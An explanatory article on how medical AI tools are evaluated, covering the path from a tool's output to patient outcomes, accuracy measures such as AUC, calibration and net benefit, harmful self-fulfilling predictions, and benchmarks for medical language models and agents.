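# Evaluating medical AI: why accuracy scores, bench tests and usability studies seldom show whether patients benefit

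## Medical decision tools, patient outcomes and the steps between them

A medical decision tool is software that informs or makes a choice about a patient's diagnosis, treatment or device. It might mark a spot that may be cancer on a chest scan, calculate a drug dose or choose a splint. Many newer tools use artificial intelligence (AI), which learns patterns from past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) dates the earliest entry to 1995, and The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) put the total at 1,614 in September 2026.

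That list only partly overlaps with the class of decision tools. Some listed devices only clean up an image, and the list omits some software that advises clinicians, which US law exempts provided the clinician can independently check the basis of the advice. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a non-binding guidance document, explains which software the agency considers exempt.

Developers mostly evaluate these tools by comparing the software's answers with known answers, bending a brace in a testing machine, watching clinicians try out the screens, or logging how often people use the product. These studies provide useful information, but they don't measure whether patients live longer, have less pain or fall less often.

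### Two example tools

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) tested an AI stethoscope that general practitioners in the UK used during routine appointments. Its software runs three algorithms, which Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* lists as detectors for heart failure (a heart that pumps too weakly for the body's needs), irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. A warning that the patient may have one of these conditions helps only if the doctor orders further tests, the tests confirm the condition and effective treatment follows.

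The other example is software that chooses the stiffness of an ankle-foot orthosis, a brace that supports the ankle. A stroke often weakens the muscles that lift the front of the foot, so the toes drag and the person may trip. The brace holds the foot up. Its stiffness is its resistance to bending, which engineers measure by flexing the brace, plotting the turning force against the angle and taking the slope of the line, in newton-metres per degree. Vaiciulis, Williston and Totah (2026) report in *Ankle-foot orthosis mechanical testing* that clinicians usually choose a brace by watching the patient walk with and without it, then adjusting by trial and error.

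Software can replace a clinician's visual judgment with a measurement. In *Single Camera-Based Gait Analysis Using Pose Estimation for Ankle-Foot Orthosis Stiffness Adjustment*, Yamamoto, Shimatani and colleagues (2025) asked 32 hospital inpatients with stroke to walk without a brace and then with a brace at four spring stiffnesses, from 0.64 to 1.74 newton-metres per degree. One camera filmed them from the side, and a pose-estimation program, which locates the joints in each frame, measured their walking speed, step length and timing. The researchers treated each patient's fastest condition as the best of the five. On average, it was 0.05 to 0.11 metres per second faster than the others.

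Even if the springs made no difference and each patient's speed merely varied from walk to walk, one of the five walks would still have been the fastest. A repeat walk with the chosen spring would have distinguished a real effect from this variation, but the study did not include one. It also measured only immediate effects.

Yi-Yoo, Gille and colleagues (2026), in *An integrated multi-variable optimization approach to tailor ankle-foot orthosis stiffness*, automated more of the choice of stiffness for ten children with cerebral palsy (a movement disorder that begins in early childhood). Each child walked at five stiffness settings. For each of 11 measurements, including ankle angle, speed, trunk sway and perceived effort, the program calculated the gap between the child's gait and typical healthy gait and divided it by the width of the normal range. It then added up the results and chose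 the setting with the smallest total. The best setting for one aspect of a child's gait could differ from the best setting for another, so the recommendation depends on what the designers include in the total. Similar tools are also moving towards everyday prescribing. Jung, Yang and Kim (2026), in *A Hierarchical Machine Learning–Based Framework for Clinical Decision Support*, developed one that uses ordinary outpatient records to help clinicians combine the components of a foot orthosis.

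### Outcomes, process measures and surrogates

A patient outcome is something patients experience, such as death, pain, disability, a fall, a new stroke or quality of life. A process measure records the care patients received, such as a referral or a prescription. Researchers use a surrogate measure in place of a patient outcome because they expect it to predict that outcome.

For the stethoscope, a newly recorded diagnosis of heart failure is a process measure, while fewer deaths, fewer hospital stays or less breathlessness would be patient outcomes. Walking speed with a brace is harder to classify. Yamamoto and colleagues chose it partly because earlier research had linked it to daily activities and participation in society, which is the reasoning behind a surrogate. Some researchers would call it a patient outcome in its own right, because people notice when they can walk faster. But a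 timed walk along 15 metres of level hospital floor differs considerably from crossing a road or avoiding falls over a winter, so it counts as a surrogate here.

### The test-treatment pathway

The test-treatment pathway is the series of steps from a tool's output to the patient's later health. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) describes how clinicians give a test, consider the result, weigh it with other evidence to reach a diagnosis, choose a treatment and carry it out. The version below also includes what the patient does, because a brace has no effect if the patient doesn't wear it.

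| Step | AI stethoscope | Orthosis software | Study that examines the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Warning of possible heart failure | Recommended stiffness | Accuracy study |
| Clinician's reading | Doctor sees the warning and believes or doubts it | Therapist understands the recommendation or misreads it | Usability test |
| Changed decision | Referral that the doctor would not otherwise have made | A different spring from the therapist's own choice | Study of uptake and of clinicians' adherence |
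| Treatment delivered | Prescription for heart failure drugs | Brace with the intended stiffness | Audit of process measures; bench test of the brace |
| Treatment used | Patient takes the tablets | Patient wears the brace | Study of patients' adherence |
| Bodily response | Less strain on the heart | Toes clear the floor, walking speeds up | Surrogate measures, including gait-laboratory tests |
| Outcome | Longer life, less breathlessness | Fewer falls, more independence | Trial with patient outcomes |

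Accuracy studies cover the start of the pathway, and they suit the stethoscope better than the brace. A heart scan can settle whether a patient has heart failure, so researchers can check the stethoscope's result against it. No scan gives the correct stiffness for a brace. A bench test, which loads the device without a patient using it in daily life, can confirm that a brace has the stiffness the software specified, but not that the specified stiffness is correct.

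Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues reviewed trials that compared diagnostic tests by what happened to patients afterwards. None of the tests in their examples used AI, but the trials show how the pathway from test to patient outcome can fail at almost any point. Patients with acute chest pain who had an exercise heart tracing went on to invasive imaging of the heart's arteries more often than patients who had a stress ultrasound, because the tracing gave more inconclusive results. In a lung cancer trial, PET scans identified patients whom surgery could not help, but just as many patients had their chests opened because surgeons still preferred to confirm the finding with the standard operation. A rapid genetic test for respiratory infections did not lead to earlier treatment because doctors waited for the slower bacterial results.

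The researchers in the lung cancer study recorded each decision along the way, so they could trace the failure to the surgeons' existing preference rather than to the PET scan. If they had counted only operations, PET would have appeared to be at fault.

Some new tests have improved patient outcomes. Fluorescence cystoscopy, a way of looking inside the bladder that makes cancers easier to see, found more early cancers. Surgeons treated them at once, and fewer cancers came back. In patients with pneumonia on ventilators, a faster laboratory test gave definitive results 2.8 days earlier on average, and those patients had fewer days of fever and spent fewer days on the ventilator.

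A test can also affect patients without changing their treatment, and accuracy studies do not detect such effects. People with low back pain who had an X-ray reported more pain and poorer health than people who had only a consultation. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues suggest that harmless abnormalities on the image may have given patients a reason to think of themselves as ill.

Losses along the pathway multiply, as an example with invented numbers for the stethoscope shows. Suppose 100 patients with undiagnosed heart failure visit a practice and doctors use the device on 50 of them. The software flags 45, a sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom a test flags) of 90%. Doctors refer 30 of the 45, 24 start treatment and 17 keep taking it. If treatment prevents a hospital admission for one in ten of those 17, the tool prevents about 1.7 admissions, or fewer if doctors would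 have found some of the patients without it. Raising sensitivity to 96% would increase the figure to 1.8, while using the device on all 100 patients at the original sensitivity would double it to 3.4. A developer who works only on accuracy may therefore be working on the step with the least room for improvement.

### Six levels of diagnostic efficacy

Researchers who review evidence on imaging have long used a ladder that runs parallel to the pathway. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, sorted studies into six levels. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, adapted them to AI software and gave typical measures for each:

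1. Technical quality: whether the software gives the same result twice, and how often it fails.
2. Diagnostic accuracy: sensitivity, and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the test clears).
3. Diagnostic thinking: whether radiologists judge differently, or better, with the software than without it.
4. Therapeutic effect: changes in treatment or follow-up examinations.
5. Patient outcome: quality of life, illness or survival.
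6. Societal effect: costs set against the health that patients gain.

Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each lower level is logically necessary, but not sufficient, for success at higher levels. The second part of that claim has held up. In the PET trial, for example, the scan was accurate but did not change management. The first part needs qualifying because, as Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues point out, a new test can help patients without being more accurate than the old one. In early breast cancer, removing only the sentinel lymph node instead of doing the older armpit dissection spares many women a swollen or numb arm. A quicker test can help through speed alone. The two positions are compatible if "necessary" means that a test must be accurate enough to act on. An evaluator who takes it to mean that a new test must be more accurate than the old one could reject a useful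 tool at level 2.

The ladder has no step between levels 4 and 5 for whether the patient receives the planned treatment and keeps using it. That omission matters little for a scan, but it leaves out much of the uncertainty about a brace that the patient has to put on every morning.

Antonissen and colleagues used the levels to sort published papers on 173 AI radiology products on the European market in March 2023. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier review from 2020, 57% addressed accuracy and about 24% addressed level 3 or higher, about the same share as in 2020. They found no peer-reviewed papers for 34% of the products. The 24% figure makes the field look somewhat better than it is, because it counts studies of radiologists reading scans with and without AI together with studies of survival.

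### How to read a randomised trial

A trial can compare patients whose clinicians have the tool with patients whose clinicians do not. In a randomised trial, chance decides who goes into each group, or arm, so that apart from luck the arms differ only in whether clinicians have the tool. A cluster randomised trial assigns whole groups, such as clinics, by chance. TRICORDER took this form because a doctor who has a new stethoscope cannot easily ignore it for half their patients. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that 96 practices with 701,933 registered patients received the device and training, while 109 practices with 851,242 patients carried on as usual.

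An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone as randomised, whether or not anybody used the tool. This matters a great deal in TRICORDER, because the *TRICORDER* abstract reports only 12,725 examinations with the AI stethoscope, fewer than two for every 100 patients registered at the practices that had it. The trial did find more heart disease among the patients examined with the device, but that comparison is biased because doctors decide whom to examine and are more likely to use a new heart device when they already suspect a heart problem. Statistical adjustment can reduce this bias but not remove it. The intention-to-treat comparison keeps the protection against it that randomisation provides, and it estimates the effect of a health service handing out the device.

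Trials usually express the difference between arms as a ratio, where 1 means no difference. A rate ratio divides the rate of new events in one arm by the rate in the other. A hazard ratio compares the risk at each moment among people who have not yet had the event, which suits deaths over a long follow-up. An odds ratio compares the odds in each arm, which are the number of people with the event divided by the number without it. If 10 of 100 people in one arm fall and 20 of 100 in the other, the odds ratio is (10/90) ÷ (20/80), or 0.44, while the ratio of the risks is 0.5. The two are nearly equal when events are rare.

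A 95% confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers calculate it by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. TRICORDER's rate ratio for detecting heart failure was 0.94, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.02. The data fit anything from 14% fewer diagnoses in the AI practices to 2% more. The interval includes 1, which means equal rates, so the trial showed no clear difference. A large gain across whole practices over the 12 months would fit the data poorly.

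A gain was plausible before the trial. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, noted that the device still had to beat an ordinary stethoscope in the hands of a thinking doctor, which is why a trial needs a comparison arm. And because heart failure detection is a process measure, a positive result would not have shown whether patients were prescribed treatment, whether they took it or whether their health later improved.

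### How many authorised devices have outcome evidence

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (*PLOS Digital Health*, 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tried to count the devices that had been evaluated for their effect on patient outcomes. They included every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025, combining the agency's list with a catalogue from the American College of Radiology and removing duplicates.

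The researchers ran an automated search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, pairing device and manufacturer names with outcome terms such as mortality and readmission. They used a second program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, then matched those numbers to published papers. Reviewers extracted the details of each trial by hand and classified it by its primary endpoint, the main result its organisers had set out to measure. Death, major illness, daily functioning, quality of life and burdensome symptoms counted as patient-centred. Hospital admissions also counted if a trial had named them as its primary endpoint.

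Of 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) had a link to a registered trial that the researchers describe as prospective, meaning it followed patients forward in time. Of these 34, 12 had posted results in the registry and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three devices (0.2% of all devices) had a trial with a patient-centred primary endpoint. Another three trials measured processes such as workflow efficiency, and the remaining 28 measured accuracy or surrogates, which the researchers grouped together. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

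Three is best read as a minimum. The method finds only publicly available evidence, so it misses companies' private studies, unregistered trials and any FDA summary that the researchers could not open. Trials that hospitals began after a device reached the market would not normally appear in the FDA's summary. The count also excludes trials that recorded deaths as a secondary result.

Other features of the count point in the opposite direction or make it harder to interpret. The paper classes four of the 34 trials as retrospective, leaving 30 that followed patients forward. The researchers had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the count cannot show that AI devices have less trial evidence than others. Not every device needs its own outcome trial, either. Antonissen and colleagues remark that software which outlines or measures structures in brain scans is poorly suited to one.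 The count also leaves out decision tools outside the FDA's authority. The list has grown by more than 250 devices since the cut-off, and the FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) records its latest update on 4 September.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports a similar pattern in what the FDA's summaries disclose about testing for 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only 368 of the summaries included any components of a study, and six of those studies were randomised trials.

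Even among the existing trials, few test tools that choose a treatment or a device. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 20 tested tools for diagnosis, seven for screening and three for treatment guidance, which would include software for choosing a brace.

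## Accuracy testing

More than half of the published papers on AI radiology products address accuracy. In an accuracy study, researchers run a tool on patients whose true condition they have established in some other way, and count how often the tool's results match it. The counting is simple, but deciding which patients to include and what to accept as the truth is harder.

### From test set to two-by-two table

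In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues calculated 32 performance measures for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, using the same patients for each measure.

The study needs a test set, a group of patients whose records the developers did not use to build the model. ADNEX's developers used the records of 5,909 women recruited between 1999 and 2012. The test set included 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019.

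An accuracy test also needs a reference standard, the best available way to establish the true answer. All the women in the test set had surgery, so doctors could examine the tumour itself. They found cancer in 434 women, or 49%.

ADNEX gives a probability of cancer, but a surgeon has to choose between an advanced operation and a more conservative one, so somebody must set a threshold. Experts often recommend 10%. A surgeon who uses that figure accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every cancer treated with one. Choosing 10% is therefore a value judgment that advanced surgery helps a woman with cancer nine times as much as it harms a woman without it. Clinicians from several countries thought anything from 5% to 40% could be reasonable. At 5% a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, and at 40% up to three for every two cancers.

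Van Calster and colleagues object to the common shortcut of choosing whichever threshold gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in the data. This treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

With the threshold at 10%, every woman falls into one of four cells:

| | Cancer | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Model's risk 10% or higher | 414 true positives (TP) | 164 false positives (FP) |
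| Model's risk below 10% | 20 false negatives (FN) | 296 true negatives (TN) |

The usual summary figures all come from these cells. In the last formula, N is the number of patients and t is the threshold.

- Sensitivity = TP ÷ (TP + FN) = 414 ÷ 434 = 95%
- Specificity = TN ÷ (TN + FP) = 296 ÷ 460 = 64%
- Positive predictive value = TP ÷ (TP + FP) = 414 ÷ 578 = 72%
- Net benefit = TP ÷ N − (FP ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t) = 414 ÷ 894 − (164 ÷ 894) × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 0.44

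Sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for patients with and without the disease, but nobody knows which group a patient belongs to when the tool runs. Positive predictive value is the proportion of patients with an alert who have the disease, so a doctor who sees an alert can use it to estimate how likely the patient is to have the disease.

Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, each given the weight that the threshold implies, here one ninth. The result means little unless it is compared with the net benefit of doing without the model. Giving nobody advanced surgery has a net benefit of zero. Giving it to all 894 women has a net benefit of 434 ÷ 894 − (460 ÷ 894) × (1 ÷ 9), or 0.43. The model's advantage over operating on everyone is about 0.014. It spares 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation, which at nine to one is equivalent to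 finding about 33 cancers, but it misses 20. The net gain, equivalent to finding 13 more cancers among the 894 women, is real but much smaller than a sensitivity of 95% might suggest. Nearly half the women had cancer, so advanced surgery for everyone was already a fairly good policy at this threshold.

### AUC and calibration

AUC, short for area under the curve, is calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one woman with cancer and one without, in which the model gave the woman with cancer the higher probability of cancer. Ties count as half. The 434 women with cancer and 460 without make 199,640 pairs, and ADNEX's AUC is 0.91. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

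The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although even the woman at highest risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur, would expose that error. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the women it assigns a 20% risk will have cancer. Researchers usually plot predicted risk against the observed rate across the whole range. A cruder check adds up the predicted probabilities to get the predicted number of cancers, then compares it with the number found. ADNEX ranked women well but underestimated risk at almost every level. It predicted about 353 cancers in the test set, which contained 434, or 23% more.

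Van Calster and colleagues then corrected the probabilities with a simple formula that preserves their order, so the AUC could not change. Sensitivity rose and specificity fell. Although the predictions were now closer to the truth, two popular measures got markedly worse: overall accuracy (the share of patients classified correctly) and the F1 score (an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value, often used in machine learning). Statisticians call a measure improper if a wrong model can be expected to score better on it than the correct one.

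*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the guidance, lists four items as essential to report: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the condition. Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values may be included as extra description. Of the 32 measures examined, only F1 failed both the test for properness and the test for a clear purpose. The paper also rejects calling a model useful because its AUC exceeds a set value, since AUC does not account for the consequences of errors.

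### One tool at two prevalences

Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the condition. A hypothetical tool that gives a yes-or-no alert has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It tests 1,000 people in a specialist clinic, where 20% have the condition, and 1,000 in a general screening programme, where 1% do.

| Per 1,000 people | Clinic, 20% prevalence | Screening, 1% prevalence |
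|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 10 |
| True alerts | 180 | 9 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 1 |
| False alarms | 80 | 99 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 69% | 8% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.171 | −0.002 |
| Net benefit of treating everyone | 0.111 | −0.100 |

In the clinic an alert is right about two times in three. In the screening programme it is wrong eleven times out of twelve. The AUC doesn't move, because it compares one person who has the condition with one who does not, and the number of people in each group makes no difference. (For a plain yes-or-no alert, it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

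Net benefit does change, and in the screening programme it falls below zero. If doctors think treatment is worthwhile only at a risk of 10% or more, and an alert means a risk of 8%, they do slightly better without the tool. Overall accuracy is also unhelpful here, because a tool that cleared everybody would be right 99% of the time. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* notes the same weakness for rare conditions.

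Researchers disagree about how to report accuracy for rare conditions. *TRIAGE* repeats a common view that AUC can look too optimistic when few people have the disease, and that a curve plotting positive predictive value against sensitivity is often more informative. Van Calster and colleagues disagree that AUC is misleading. They argue that it measures ranking, and that the alternative curve ignores true negatives, the people without the disease whom the tool correctly leaves unflagged. Readers can judge how useful an alert is from net benefit and the predictive value at the prevalence where they work, without giving up the AUC.

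### What the figures leave out

Suppose the clinic in the table uses the tool to look for heart failure. Of the 180 patients with a correct alert, doctors had already diagnosed 150. Another 10 are too frail for further treatment. That leaves 20 people whose care could change, and the clinic must also follow up 80 false alarms to find them. The sensitivity is still 90%, because it counts a diagnosis already in the notes the same as one that nobody suspected.

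*From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions for clinicians reading an AI study, and the first is which decision the tool changes. A tool that "predicts deterioration" has no obvious use until someone specifies what staff should do differently when the warning appears, such as checking the patient at the bedside or transferring them to intensive care. A prediction can have excellent sensitivity, specificity, AUC and calibration even if nobody can act on it.

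False alarms lead to extra scans and worry, and they use up appointments that other patients need. Sensitivity does not measure them. Specificity does, but it makes them seem few, because 90% sounds reassuring even though it means about 99 false alarms when 990 healthy people take the test.

Net benefit is the only one of these figures that weighs false positives against true positives. The weight comes from the chosen risk threshold, which is a matter of opinion and can differ between patients and between health systems. The calculation also assumes that clinicians act on every alert and that treatment does as much good as the threshold implies. The ADNEX model's calculated net benefit would still be 0.44 if surgeons ignored it.

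### How a good score can mislead

Case mix is the most common source of error. If a tool detects 98% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, its sensitivity is 90% in a test set where 80% of the cases are severe, but 71% in a practice where 30% are. Its performance on each kind of patient is the same in both settings. The AUC would fall too, so it stays stable, as in the table above, only when the patients are similar. ADNEX's figures also describe a particular group, women who had surgery, and may not apply to women whose doctors preferred to monitor the tumour.

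The reference labels can also be wrong. If the reference standard in the screening programme with ten true cases mislabelled 5% of the 990 healthy people as ill, it would add about 50 false cases to the ten real ones. A perfect tool would flag only the real cases, so the study would record its sensitivity as 10 out of 60, or 17%. A worse tool that had learned to repeat the reference's mistakes would score 100%. The same problem could arise with software that chooses a brace. If developers score it against past prescriptions, a perfect score means that it agrees with past prescribers, who worked by trial and error.

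Accuracy tests often use doctors' opinions as the reference, but doctors don't fully agree. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), three physicians checked the same written answers for particular medical actions. Their agreement was 0.784 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. An automatic grader agreed with the physicians slightly better, at 0.804. Once a system agrees with doctors as well as they agree with each other, a higher score may only mean that it matches one panel's habits more closely.

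Accuracy scores also depend on how researchers select and edit the cases. Wu and colleagues started from 4,356 written questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians sampled these for questions with enough detail and clinical importance, which produced 149 candidates and a final set of 100. In 61% of cases, the reviewers made small changes to the recommendations or filled in missing details. The researchers acknowledge that the added information may have helped both the software and the doctors they tested. This editing makes the scoring fairer, but family doctors will still see patients whose information has those gaps.

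Finally, hospitals differ in the patients they receive and in how they take measurements and treat patients, and all of this changes over time. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, therefore stress the need to test a model in the populations and settings where people will use it. A test of this kind revealed ADNEX's 23% shortfall, a systematic underestimate of cancer risk that a hospital would have missed if it had looked only at the AUC of 0.91. Because hospitals differ, an AUC of 0.91 for one model in one hospital and 0.88 for another model elsewhere cannot establish which model is better. Researchers would have to run both on the same patients.

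### When an accurate prediction harms patients

Wrong labels and unrepresentative patients distort the estimate of how well a tool predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem, in which a model predicts well both before and after a hospital adopts it, but using it makes patients worse off.

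In one example, a hospital decides to reserve radiotherapy for the people with end-stage cancer who are likely to live longest, because the treatment has side effects. Researchers train a model on past records, and it correctly learns that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so these are the patients the treatment was helping. Without it they die sooner, as the model predicted, which makes the model appear more accurate.

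The paper makes the argument in general terms, and the numbers here are invented to illustrate it. A hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Six months later, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group are alive. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow group, but without it only 20 of the fast group would survive. A model trained on these results predicts survival of 70% for the slow group and 50% for the fast group. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%, so the fast group no longer gets radiotherapy. Deaths rise from 80 to 110, yet the model's AUC also rises, from 0.60 to 0.75, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

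The reverse can happen with a preventive drug. Suppose that without the drug, 40 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people would have a heart attack, and that at first nobody gets it. Doctors then start giving it to the high-risk group, which cuts that group's heart attacks from 40 to 20.

| Invented example | Treated before the model | Treated after | Bad outcomes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
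| Radiotherapy | All 200 patients | 100 with slow-growing tumours | Deaths rise from 80 to 110 | Rises from 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Preventive drug | Nobody | 100 at high risk | Heart attacks fall from 50 to 30 | Falls from 0.70 to 0.60 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the first model and withdraw the second.

Calibration does change in both cases. The model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours, and 20% of patients survived. It predicted heart attacks in 40% of high-risk people, and 20% had them. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result about models that are well calibrated on historical data. If such a model stays well calibrated once doctors use it, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the treatment has no effect, which is a sign that the model is useless for the decision.

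The direction of the error helps to tell the two examples apart, since patients did worse than predicted in the first and better in the second, but only if nothing else has changed. A different mix of patients could produce the same error, as ADNEX's underestimate shows. Retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for poor calibration, would make things worse in the radiotherapy case. The new model would be well calibrated, but it would have learned that 20% of people with fast-growing tumours survive, and would recommend withholding treatment from them with more confidence.

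The mathematical results assume two groups of patients, an old policy that treated either everyone or no one, and a mix of patients that stays the same. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, and the researchers leave that case to future work. In their simulations, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC even with ordinary-sized treatment effects. Doctors do withhold treatment because of predictions. The researchers cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which exists partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

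The hospital needed to know what would happen to each patient with radiotherapy and without it, but the model predicted only what happened under the old policy. Some models estimate both, but they need either large randomised trials of the treatment or records good enough to rule out hidden differences between treated and untreated patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model is safe to use with a cluster randomised trial that compares caregivers who have the model with caregivers who do not.

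### Benchmarks for language models

The same questions apply to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but they are harder to answer because these models write advice instead of giving a probability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Early medical benchmarks used exam questions. The model gives one answer to each question, and its score is the percentage that match the answer key.

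The best models have little room left to improve on accuracy tests. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the main results of a comparison that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on US licensing-exam questions, ahead of two products made for clinicians, OpenEvidence at 89.6% and UpToDate at 88.4%. The gap was wider on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and the two clinical products about 62%.

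The makers of the clinical products objected at once. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that peer reviewers had already raised a serious concern that the general models may have been trained on the test questions and their answers. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer wrote of "fundamental flaws" in the design and the conclusions. Oermann's team responded by adding 100 real questions from physicians and having blinded physicians judge the answers. The general models did better again. A later preprint ranked OpenEvidence first, but the company had helped collect the data and had paid the physicians who served as judges.

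Wu and colleagues also found that the clinical products performed better, using a different kind of benchmark. For each of their 100 cases they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that a doctor should recommend (a score of 7 or more) counts as an error of omission, and recommending one that a doctor should not (3 or less) counts as an error of commission. Errors are more severe the further the rating is from 5, but an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. An automatic grader matches each model's written plan to the list.

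Twenty recent language models and four clinical products that search medical sources before answering made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, so every system did better than inaction.

The researchers also made ten versions of each case with changes that should not have affected the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on these versions. To guard against contamination, the researchers kept some cases private. When they deliberately trained two models on the public cases, those models scored nearly perfectly on the public set but not on the private one, so comparing the two scores would reveal this kind of cheating.

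The number of omissions partly reflects strict grading, since the grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might supply without prompting. The percentages therefore describe what could go wrong if a clinician followed the model's plan exactly and added nothing. Finding out how clinicians actually use such answers requires usability testing.

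In *IatroBench* (2026), all six models also scored higher for harm from omission than for harm from wrong advice. However, Claude Opus was the main grader, and it also had the lowest score for omission harm of the six.

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, is the current standard for comparing general models. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 conversations between clinicians and a model, in which the model must write the next reply. Physicians write a separate scoring guide for each conversation. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, the guides cover accuracy, safety, communication, completeness and whether the reply sends the patient for more urgent care when necessary. The final score also adjusts for length, because longer answers can otherwise score higher under automatic grading.

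OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each reply earns part of the points, so a score of 63% does not mean that 37% of the replies were wrong. The cases are also harder than everyday ones. According to *HealthBench Professional*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, OpenAI chose them partly because they were difficult for its own models. That lowers the scores, and it may lower those of OpenAI's models more than those of its rivals. However, OpenAI had its own GPT-5.4 grade the Claude models' answers, which could bias the comparison in OpenAI's favor. Differences of two or three points between companies are therefore hard to interpret.

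Physicians provide a more useful comparison. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 outscored doctors who had unlimited time and web access. This shows that the models can write better answers to these questions than doctors do, by the standard of other doctors. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is still too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Adam Rodman, a physician and one of the senior researchers on the NOHARM benchmark, thinks patient outcomes may be the wrong test for OpenEvidence and UpToDate, which he regards as reference works. His point is reasonable when a doctor looks up a dose, but weaker when a tool proposes a whole plan of care.

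### Scoring the process as well as the answer

Newer systems, known as agents, can look through a patient's record, order tests and change course when results arrive. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring only the final answer does not work for agents. For example, when a patient arrives at an emergency department with abdominal pain, one agent might take a history, order blood tests and then choose a scan, while another orders every scan available. Both may reach the right diagnosis, and a conventional benchmark would score them equally.

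The proposal is to also score whether each action was sensible at that point in the process, whether the agent acted safely along the way, and whether it avoided needless tests, referrals and costs. An agent would fail on safety if it recommended a drug without checking whether the patient can take it. Since good doctors may handle the same patient differently, an expert panel would define a range of acceptable routes instead of a single correct one. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* makes a related case for judging whether the reasoning shown to clinicians is sound and fits the patient's situation, as well as measuring decisions and patient outcomes.

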